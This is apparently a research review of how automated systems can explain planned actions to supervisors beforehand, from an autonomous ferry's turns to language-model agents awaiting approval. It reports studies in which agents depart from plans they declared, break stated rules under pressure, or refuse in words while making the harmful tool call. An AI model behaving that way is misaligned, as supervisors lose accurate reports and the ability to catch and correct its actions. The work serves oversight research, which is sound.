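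Usefulness fell when the voice said nothing, but did not fall significantly when it spoke 20 seconds late. A delay works for news that a passenger can hear at any time, such as a later arrival, but not for the ferry, where 20 seconds is a third of the officer's lead time.

Passengers also interpreted silence differently. Some took it to mean that nothing needed their attention, while others wondered whether the car had noticed the event at all. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Passengers who already trusted automated cars rated the selective voice more favourably, with a correlation of 0.79 between prior trust and ratings of appropriateness. If supervisors are similar, those most comfortable with a silent system may also be the least inclined to check it.

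These participants were passengers with nothing to approve, and the voice spoke during or after events instead of before them. A supervisor needs confirmation more than a passenger does. If the ferry's screen is blank while a cargo ship approaches, the officer has to know whether the software has detected the ship and plans to hold course, or has failed to detect it.

Explanations on request would leave this choice to the officer, but people ask when something puzzles them. The safety driver who saw the self-driving car stop near a traffic cone thought the reason was obvious and might never have asked. A turn that looks sensible but is made for a bad reason would go unquestioned in the same way. Asking also takes time, so an officer in a hurry may not bother.

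One compromise is to show the action, its time and one reason for every predicted manoeuvre, and give the rest on request. The software has already scored the alternatives, so it could answer most questions without another search. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one suggested that the system could offer the first one. Zhang and colleagues propose a more automatic system that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. A wrong estimate could hide the reason from an officer who needs it, so it would need separate testing.

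### Messages in stages

A system can also spread the information over time. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested this with 32 people in a driving simulator, where the car had to hand back control at motorway exits it could predict well in advance. A staged request gave information first, then a warning, and finally a command to take over. Compared with a single request, it led drivers to look at the road and take over faster, increased their trust and reduced their mental workload.

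The benefit was greatest for women and for drivers who waited for the command before they responded. The earlier stages apparently prepared the drivers who waited. The staged version presumably also gave them earlier notice, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time rather than the stages.

On the ferry, stages could match what the software knows at each moment:

| Time before the turn | Message | What the officer can do |
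|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Cargo ship ahead. A turn is possible. | Look outside, call the other ship |
| 60 seconds | Turning 15° to starboard. Passing at 400 m instead of 50 m. | Approve, refuse or ask for alternatives |
| 10 seconds | Turning now unless you take over. | Confirm that nothing has changed |

An officer who reads the first message has less to read in the second, so $T_{\text{need}}$ falls just as the exact prediction becomes available. This could create a usable window where there would otherwise be none. But the cargo ship, unlike a motorway exit, may turn away after the first message. The more stages there are, the more often the system will announce something that never happens.

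### Forecasts that change

The ferry's software repeats its search every few seconds. Small changes in the radar data could make the screen show a turn in 60 seconds, then in 75, then no turn, then the original turn again. An officer halfway through the first message would have to start over each time. There is little direct research on how supervisors handle explanations that change as they read them, so the remedies here are based on reasoning.

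One remedy is to announce a turn only after several searches agree. If the software requires three in a row, five seconds apart, the officer loses ten seconds of warning. Suppose each search has a 20% chance of predicting a turn that won't happen. Three in a row would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but the real rate would be higher because the searches use much of the same radar data and the same assumptions about the cargo ship.

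A bigger difficulty is that the plan may change after the officer approves the turn. If the ferry now has to turn 45 degrees instead of 15, or avoid a fishing boat instead of the cargo ship, the officer has not approved what it is about to do. The software could treat the approval as valid only within stated limits, such as a turn to starboard of no more than 30 degrees that leaves at least 300 metres to every known vessel. Outside those limits, it would request approval again. There may be no time for the officer to respond, in which case the software would take the default action.

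When the software cancels a turn, it should explain the cancellation too. "Turn cancelled: cargo ship has changed course" takes a few seconds to read, and the officer can check it from the window. If the turn message vanished without explanation, the officer would have to guess whether the danger had passed or the software had lost track of the ship.

### False alarms

Announcing turns earlier produces more announcements of turns that never happen. Suppose a ferry has 1,000 encounters and turns in 50 of them, and that 95% of officers can respond within 120 seconds, 85% within 60 seconds and 30% within 30 seconds. The figures below are invented.

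| Lead time | Real turns announced | False announcements | Announcements that come true | Real turns an officer has time to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 s | 40 | 48 | 45% | 38 |
| 60 s | 45 | 19 | 70% | 38 |
| 30 s | 49 | 5 | 91% | 15 |

With 120 seconds of notice, officers have no more chances to refuse a turn than with 60, but they get more than twice as many false announcements. With 30 seconds, nearly every announcement is right, but most come too late.

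The false announcements are numerous because turns are rare. At 120 seconds the software wrongly announces a turn in only 5% of the encounters without one, but there are 950 such encounters.

Officers who see half the announcements fail may stop reading them, including the ones that matter. The evidence for this on ships is indirect. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, 11 of 37 captains rated the bridge equipment's messages and alarms as ineffective in their most stressful emergency, but they did not say false alarms were the reason. *To Explain or Not to Explain* raises the concern that passengers given too many explanations might switch them off or overlook a critical one, but does not test it.

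Sometimes an announced turn doesn't happen because the explanation was useful. For example, the officer might read that the ferry will turn, call the cargo ship and agree on a different way to pass. Logging this as a false alarm could lead engineers to shorten the lead time and take away the officer's chance to make such calls. The log should therefore record why any announced turn did not happen.

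### A reason that sounds right

Some officers may instead believe every message. The software fills in a fixed template, so a reason based on a faulty radar track reads as smoothly as one based on a good track. Madsen and colleagues observed a tendency towards passive decisions in their simulator tests, which is one warning sign.

Seafarers are aware of this risk. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents worried about faulty sensors, false or jammed satellite positions, extra alarms and the loss of skills. One feared that the officer "would stop thinking by himself". Several were most concerned about junior officers, who might never learn to judge traffic on their own.

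The same people reported that they seldom followed the assistant against their own judgment. They saw images of two traffic situations and described what they would do, then saw the images again with the assistant's decision and the importance it gave to speed and rudder. Most disagreed with the statement that they had then changed their intentions (median answer 2 out of 5).

This is weak evidence against over-reliance. The assistant was always right, and most respondents had already given the expected answer, so they had little reason to change it. Measuring over-reliance would have required including some wrong recommendations and counting how many people accepted them.

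The survey's procedure suggests a remedy, having the officer make a judgment before the reason appears. On the ferry, the screen could show the cargo ship and ask "Hold course or turn?" before showing the software's choice. If the two agreed, the officer could move on quickly. The extra step would take several seconds, and officers would probably resent it on the tenth routine crossing of the day. It might work better in training, or for a small random sample of turns.

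Another remedy is to give reasons that the officer can check. The screen in the study by Jose and colleagues lists the vessels the software has detected. An officer who sees five boats from the window but only four on the list can tell that the software has missed one, which comparing passing distances could not reveal.

### Showing uncertainty

The message could also include the software's confidence level. If it gave a range of 30 to 90 seconds instead of an exact time, the officer would know to keep watching, and a turn after 80 seconds would no longer count as a false announcement.

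A confidence figure for the ferry could mean the probability that the ferry will turn, that the cargo ship would otherwise pass dangerously close, or that the turn is safe. Repeated simulations can estimate the first fairly easily, but the officer mainly needs the third.

Suppose the radar misses a small boat to starboard. The real planner and the simulated one have the same incomplete data, so every simulation leads to the same turn. The software could correctly announce with 99% confidence that the ferry will turn, even though the turn would take it towards the boat. An officer who read "99%" as a measure of safety would be less likely to look out of the window.

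Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, tested a confidence display in a simple ship collision avoidance task. Their decision aid was highly reliable but sometimes wrong, and they wanted people to follow its advice more selectively. Some recommendations came with a single measure of confidence that reflected how difficult the case was. The study's title suggests that such a number won't necessarily solve the problem.

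Stated confidence based on the difficulty of the situation is closer to what an officer needs than confidence based on the stability of the forecast. The ferry's software could lower its stated confidence when vessels are close together, when a radar track is new, or when small changes to the inputs would reverse the decision. The message might read "Uncertain: radar track of cargo ship is only 20 seconds old". The officer could then take a bearing or call the other ship, if the message arrives early enough.

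## Can it be done for learned controllers and language-model agents?

The ferry's planner suits ahead-of-time explanation unusually well, because software can copy it, run the copy on predicted positions and derive a reason from its scores. Many newer systems are harder to explain this way, including the neural networks that steer some cars and robots and the language-model agents that book travel, issue refunds or change code. These agents act through tool calls, which are commands to other software.

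| | Ferry's planner | Neural controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software rerun the decision? | Yes | Usually | Yes, but the result may vary |
| Where does a reason come from? | Labelled costs | Nothing built in | The agent's own text |
| What must the simulation predict? | Positions and speeds | Often camera images | Websites, files and people |

A neural controller calculates commands from sensor readings. An exact copy normally gives the same commands for the same readings, so the search that finds the ferry's turn could also find a car's next lane change. The search would need realistic sensor readings from the simulated future, which learned driving simulators cannot yet supply reliably. It would also produce only a steering angle, without a reason such as "collision risk" or "Rule 14".

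Engineers can obtain a reason for a controller's action by building named concepts into its network, as in CW-Net. They can also delete objects from the simulated scene and run the controller again, as Yaacov and colleagues did with the obstacles in their crash simulations. Deletion can identify an object as a cause only if someone thought to delete it. The altered scene may also be unlike anything in the network's training, in which case the result is weak evidence about the original decision.

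A language model can write out its reasons in ordinary sentences, but those sentences may not match what the agent does.

### Rehearsing an agent

A language-model agent reaches its decision point when it sends a tool call. Software could run a copy of the agent in a copy of its surroundings and record which call it makes. However, the same input can produce different outputs and explanations on each run, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. A single run of the copy therefore shows only one call the agent might make.

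More rehearsals give a better estimate of what an agent will do. One method in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) runs a model through 25 scripted situations, twice each, and predicts its behaviour from the share of runs in which it takes a given action. Fifty runs can still miss rare behaviour, since an agent that breaks a rule in 3% of runs will show no violation in fifty independent rehearsals about 22% of the time.

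Asking an agent for a reason can also change its behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that requesting an explanation can make a model's answers worse. The ferry's software avoids this problem because the outer simulation does not affect the real planner. With an agent, the software could question a copy, but the original might decide differently from the copy.

Some agents may be predictable without any explanation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from some of their responses and used those beliefs to predict other responses. The more capable models behaved more consistently across settings, so an observer needed less information about each one. Models have a mixed record at predicting their own behavior. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that models such as GPT-4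 did this fairly well. But the models were hardly better than chance at predicting which of two equally applicable rules they would follow, a task closer to what a supervisor needs from a reason.

### Announced plans and actual actions

The easiest forecast of an agent's behaviour to get is its plan. For example, a shop's agent might output a plan with four steps: read the refund policy, check the order, calculate the compensation and pay it. A supervisor who approves this plan is relying on the agent to complete all four steps in that order.

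Agents often don't. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in the planned order, with extra actions allowed in between. These are the results for the model that kept to its plans most often, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

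| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 27% | 37% | 21% | 0% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 45% | 39% | 31% | 10% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 68% | 69% | 64% | 45% |
| Software repairs | 25% | 26% | 16% | 21% |

Some of the figures for long plans rest on few cases. The lowest overall result was 12%, for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs.

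The percentages are also rough because it is hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed with each other only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program agreed with them about as well. Some departures from a plan are sensible, since an agent learns things as it goes, but the agent is still doing something other than what the supervisor approved.

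Software can force an agent to keep to its plan. On the household tasks, DeepSeek succeeded 48% of the time when it could see the plan but wasn't made to follow it. Success rose to 56% when a program made it follow a fixed plan without revisions, 84% when the program divided the task into subgoals and handed them out, and 92% when the program carried out several plans and kept the best result. An agent could not use the last method with real refunds, because it would have to issue several refunds and keep one. The fixed plan would be the easiest to announce, but it improved success the least.

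A supervisor may not be able to tell whether a plan is good by reading it. When an AI judge rated the quality of the household plans, its ratings barely correlated with the agent's success (at most 0.18). People might judge better, but Oota and colleagues did not test them.

A supervisor who edits an agent's plan without understanding the task could also make its results worse. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent, in most of which the agent was told to follow a given plan. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved results, but a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

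General promises are even less informative than plans. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents expressed a strong commitment to their rules before every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the promise was the same each time, it could not help anyone identify the runs in which agents would break their rules.

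An agent's text can even contradict an action it takes at the same time. *Mind the GAP* (2026) warns that a model may refuse to describe how to access patient records and still make the tool call that retrieves them. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), an AI judge examined 16,822 cases in which models made substantive tool calls during a safety test. In 8.57% of them, the model refused or objected in words while taking the harmful action. The rate was 50% for Llama-4-Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1. A supervisor who reads only the text would think these agents had behaved well, so the screen needs to show the pending tool call itself.

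### Do a model's reasons help people predict it?

If a bank's model rejects a loan "because the applicant's income is too low", a reader should be able to guess what the model would do if the income were higher. Researchers call this property of an explanation counterfactual simulatability. To measure it, they show someone a model's answer to one question, ask them to predict its answer to a similar one, and test how much the model's explanation helps.

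Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Five other AI models made the predictions. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. If the explanation raises it from 70% to 79%, that is 9 of the 30 possible points, a normalised gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

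Most of that benefit did not depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained. The model's own explanation was consistently better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight and gave the principle of not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so a supervisor who had accepted the stated principle would have predicted the wrong action.

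People seem to gain less from a model's self-explanations than AI predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain in accuracy is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance, but the gain in confidence is large. This combination is bad for a supervisor, because someone who feels sure of what an agent will do has less reason to check.

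The volunteers' comments suggest that they did best when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, and that a persuasive detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct guess. "Refunds 15% on orders more than five days late" would therefore probably be more useful to a shop's supervisor than a paragraph about fairness to customers. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may explain themselves better, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading companies' models.

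Whether a model writes its explanation before or after answering also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared step-by-step reasoning that three small models wrote before answering with justifications they wrote afterwards. The reasoning raised an AI judge's accuracy at predicting the models' answers by 18 to 24 percentage points, and the justifications raised it by only 3 to 4. But much of the advantage came from information about the question. The Llama model's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers, and by 18 when it predicted the other models' answers. This may be less of a drawback for a supervisor, who needs to know whether an action is right as well as whether it will happen.

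### Previewing several futures

An agent's supervisor may care more about an action's consequences than the reasoning behind it. In *From Control to Foresight*, He and Lim (2026) propose "simulation in the loop", in which a person previews several possible futures before the agent commits to one.

Their example is an agent that plans a trip through several cities and wants to book a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. Ordinarily it would propose the flight and ask for approval. With simulation, the screen would show this flight with a 30% risk of delay, a later flight that costs $50 more and has no such risk, and a flight to a different airport. The person could compare them and might discover an option they would not have thought to ask about.

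The idea is much like the ferry's message, which compares the turn with the original route. It has the same tradeoff between looking further ahead and being right. Showing more alternatives also gives the person more to read. A detailed simulation takes longer to run, but a rough one may leave out something important.

He and Lim did not build or test the system, and the 30% in their example is hypothetical. A real system would need a source for such a figure. They warn that a language model asked to imagine the future may invent events, overlook important links or be too optimistic. A program can test code by running it in a protected copy of a computer, but it can't test a customer's response to an email that way.

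### Letting the agent look ahead

Later in 2026, *DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues) introduced SimAct, a working system that plays out an agent's plans in a simulated city. The agent organises a person's day of driving: when to leave, which way to go, and where to park and refuel. It proposes up to four plans. SimAct copies the current state of the city and plays each plan to the end of the day, using only what the agent could know at that moment, such as typical traffic, forecasts and accidents it has already seen. Of the plans that complete the day, SimAct recommends the one with the lowest combined penalty for time, lateness and money spent. The agent may accept or ignore the recommendation.

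The researchers tested eight agents on 144 difficult days. An agent scored 100 if its day cost no more than that of a reference planner given all the information in advance. The score halved for every 10% of extra cost, and an incomplete day scored zero. With SimAct, the average score rose from 34.6 to 48.2, and every agent improved, by between 7.9 and 24.2 points.

Days that ended without enough fuel or charge for the next day's drive, previously the largest group of failures, fell from 94 to 17. In every such failure by four of the agents, including two Claude models, the agent's record had mentioned the next day's drive. A supervisor who saw the fuel requirement in the agent's reasoning might have assumed that the plan met it, but the simulation would have shown that it didn't.

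For two of the agents, Hu and colleagues separated the effect of the simulation from that of being told to think ahead:

| Version | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No preview | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Agent predicts the outcomes itself | 34.0 | 24.1 |
| Simulation without a recommendation | 41.2 | 32.2 |
| Full SimAct | 44.3 | 37.5 |

An agent's own forecast was a poor substitute for a simulation and made one of the two agents worse. This supports the warning about imagined futures in the simulation-in-the-loop proposal.

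The test favoured SimAct in two ways. The forecast ran in the same simulator as the "real" day, so its model of the city was correct apart from the events it could not foresee. The tool also ranked plans by the same costs that determined the score, although more than half of the average gain remained without those costs. Even so, the forecast was sometimes worse than the agent's own judgment. Forcing GPT-6 Sol to follow the recommendation lowered its score from 50.7 to 40.6. When the advice was optional, it scored 59.7 but left home later, so the share of appointments it reached on time fell from 93% to 75%.

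SimAct informs only the agent, but it calculates each plan's lateness, waiting time, spending and remaining energy, which is most of what an ahead-of-time explanation for a person would need. A driver could read, for example, "Leave at 1:05. Leaving at 12:30 would mean waiting 35 minutes at the hospital." Nobody has tested whether such a message would help the driver spot a bad plan.

An earlier study, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), found that agents made poor use of simulations. The researchers let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their surroundings while they solved puzzles, navigated rooms and moved objects. With this option, six did worse on average, two improved slightly and one stayed the same. GPT-5 used the simulation in only 21% of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its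 success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Forcing the agents to simulate before every action made the results even worse.

The copy was perfect, so the problem was how the agents used it. Some repeatedly simulated the same thing without making progress. Others tested only their first idea and took a plausible result as confirmation.

SimAct also requires simulation, at the start of the day and after any departure from the plan, yet it helped every agent. It simulates several whole plans, compares them and returns a few relevant numbers, whereas the earlier agents had to choose single actions to simulate and interpret the results themselves. That may explain the difference in results, but the SimAct agents were also newer and had a different task. People who preview an agent's possible futures could have the same trouble as the earlier agents, especially if they look only at the future they already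 favour.

### Before an irreversible action

Some actions deserve a check whatever the plan was, because nobody can undo them. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured what an overseer can achieve with such a check. AI models oversaw agents that handled refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop.

Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the overseer saw everything the agent had done so far and the action it was about to take. The overseer could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another. After a replacement, the agent continued alone. The researchers repeated the rest of the run five times with the replacement and five times with the original action, so they could subtract the successes that would have happened without the replacement.

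The overseers watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were going well, without knowing which were which.

| Overseer | Change in success, failing runs | False alarms, good runs | Change in success, good runs | Tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 | 1,732 |
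| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 | 1,008 |

Stepping in helped substantially on the failing runs and did no measurable harm on the good ones. The two best overseers also wrote the most tokens (short pieces of text) at each check. Because there were only five overseers, this is weak evidence that more time to think leads to better decisions.

A wrong correction can still do damage. In a separate test, models saw a complete failed run and chose one action to change. In one run, the agent's mistake was in its final email to a customer. Nine models rewrote that email, and each repaired the run in at least four of five attempts. Another model instead changed the amount of an earlier refund, and all five of its attempts failed. When the researchers left that refund unchanged, the agent recovered without help in three of five attempts.

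GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at explaining failures afterwards than at preventing them. Its corrections raised success by 45.2 points when it saw the whole run and knew the run had failed, compared with 30.6 when it had to act during the run. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or check an order. The agent then carried on and could repeat its mistake. The best moment to intervene may be when the agent is about to act on its error, even though an overseer who speaks up earlier has more time.

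Failures made up 71% of the runs in this experiment and would be much rarer in a working shop. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs would fail. At the rates in the table, Claude Haiku 5.5 would interrupt about 38 of the 950 successful runs, and GPT-6 Luna about 304. Such interruptions did little harm in the simulated shop, but a person would have to deal with them.

The experiment shows that a record of past actions and the exact next action can be enough for an AI overseer to catch many mistakes. It did not vary whether the overseer received a reason for the next action. A busy person might not read such a long record and might gain more from a short reason.

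### What an approval request should show

According to He and Lim, people who supervise agents today typically approve or correct one action at a time, without seeing what it will lead to. This gives them control but hardly any explanation. In He and Lim's flight example, the supervisor sees that the proposed ticket is available and cheaper than the others, but not that the connection is risky.

Time is less of a problem for agents than on the ferry, where a cargo ship keeps coming while the officer reads. An agent can usually wait before it sends a refund. Exceptions include a fare that is about to expire or an attack on a computer network. For most office work, the lead time can be as long as the supervisor likes, and the main demand is on their attention.

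The software also doesn't have to predict the action if it waits until the agent has written the tool call. It can then hold the call for approval and show the supervisor exactly what it contains. Showing a plan at the start lets the supervisor object earlier, but the agent may not follow the plan, as the figures on declared plans show. Approving the plan should therefore not count as approving every later action.

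A useful request might read: "Refund €26.55 on order 41035? It arrived six days late, and the current policy pays 15% after five days. The refund cannot be reversed." The program should take the amount from the tool call and the delivery date from the shop's records. It should also link to the policy so the supervisor can check the agent's reading of it. If the program instead copied all of this from the agent's summary, any error in the summary would be presented to the supervisor as fact.

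There could still be too many requests for the supervisor to review. Runs in the simulated shop averaged 17 checks, so 1,000 tasks would produce about 17,000 requests. One solution is to have an AI overseer screen the requests and pass on only those where it would step in. If it stepped in at Claude Haiku 5.5's rates and 50 of the tasks were failing, the supervisor would see about 87 requests, more than half of them from failing tasks. They could spend several minutes on each, but would never see the mistakes the overseer missed.
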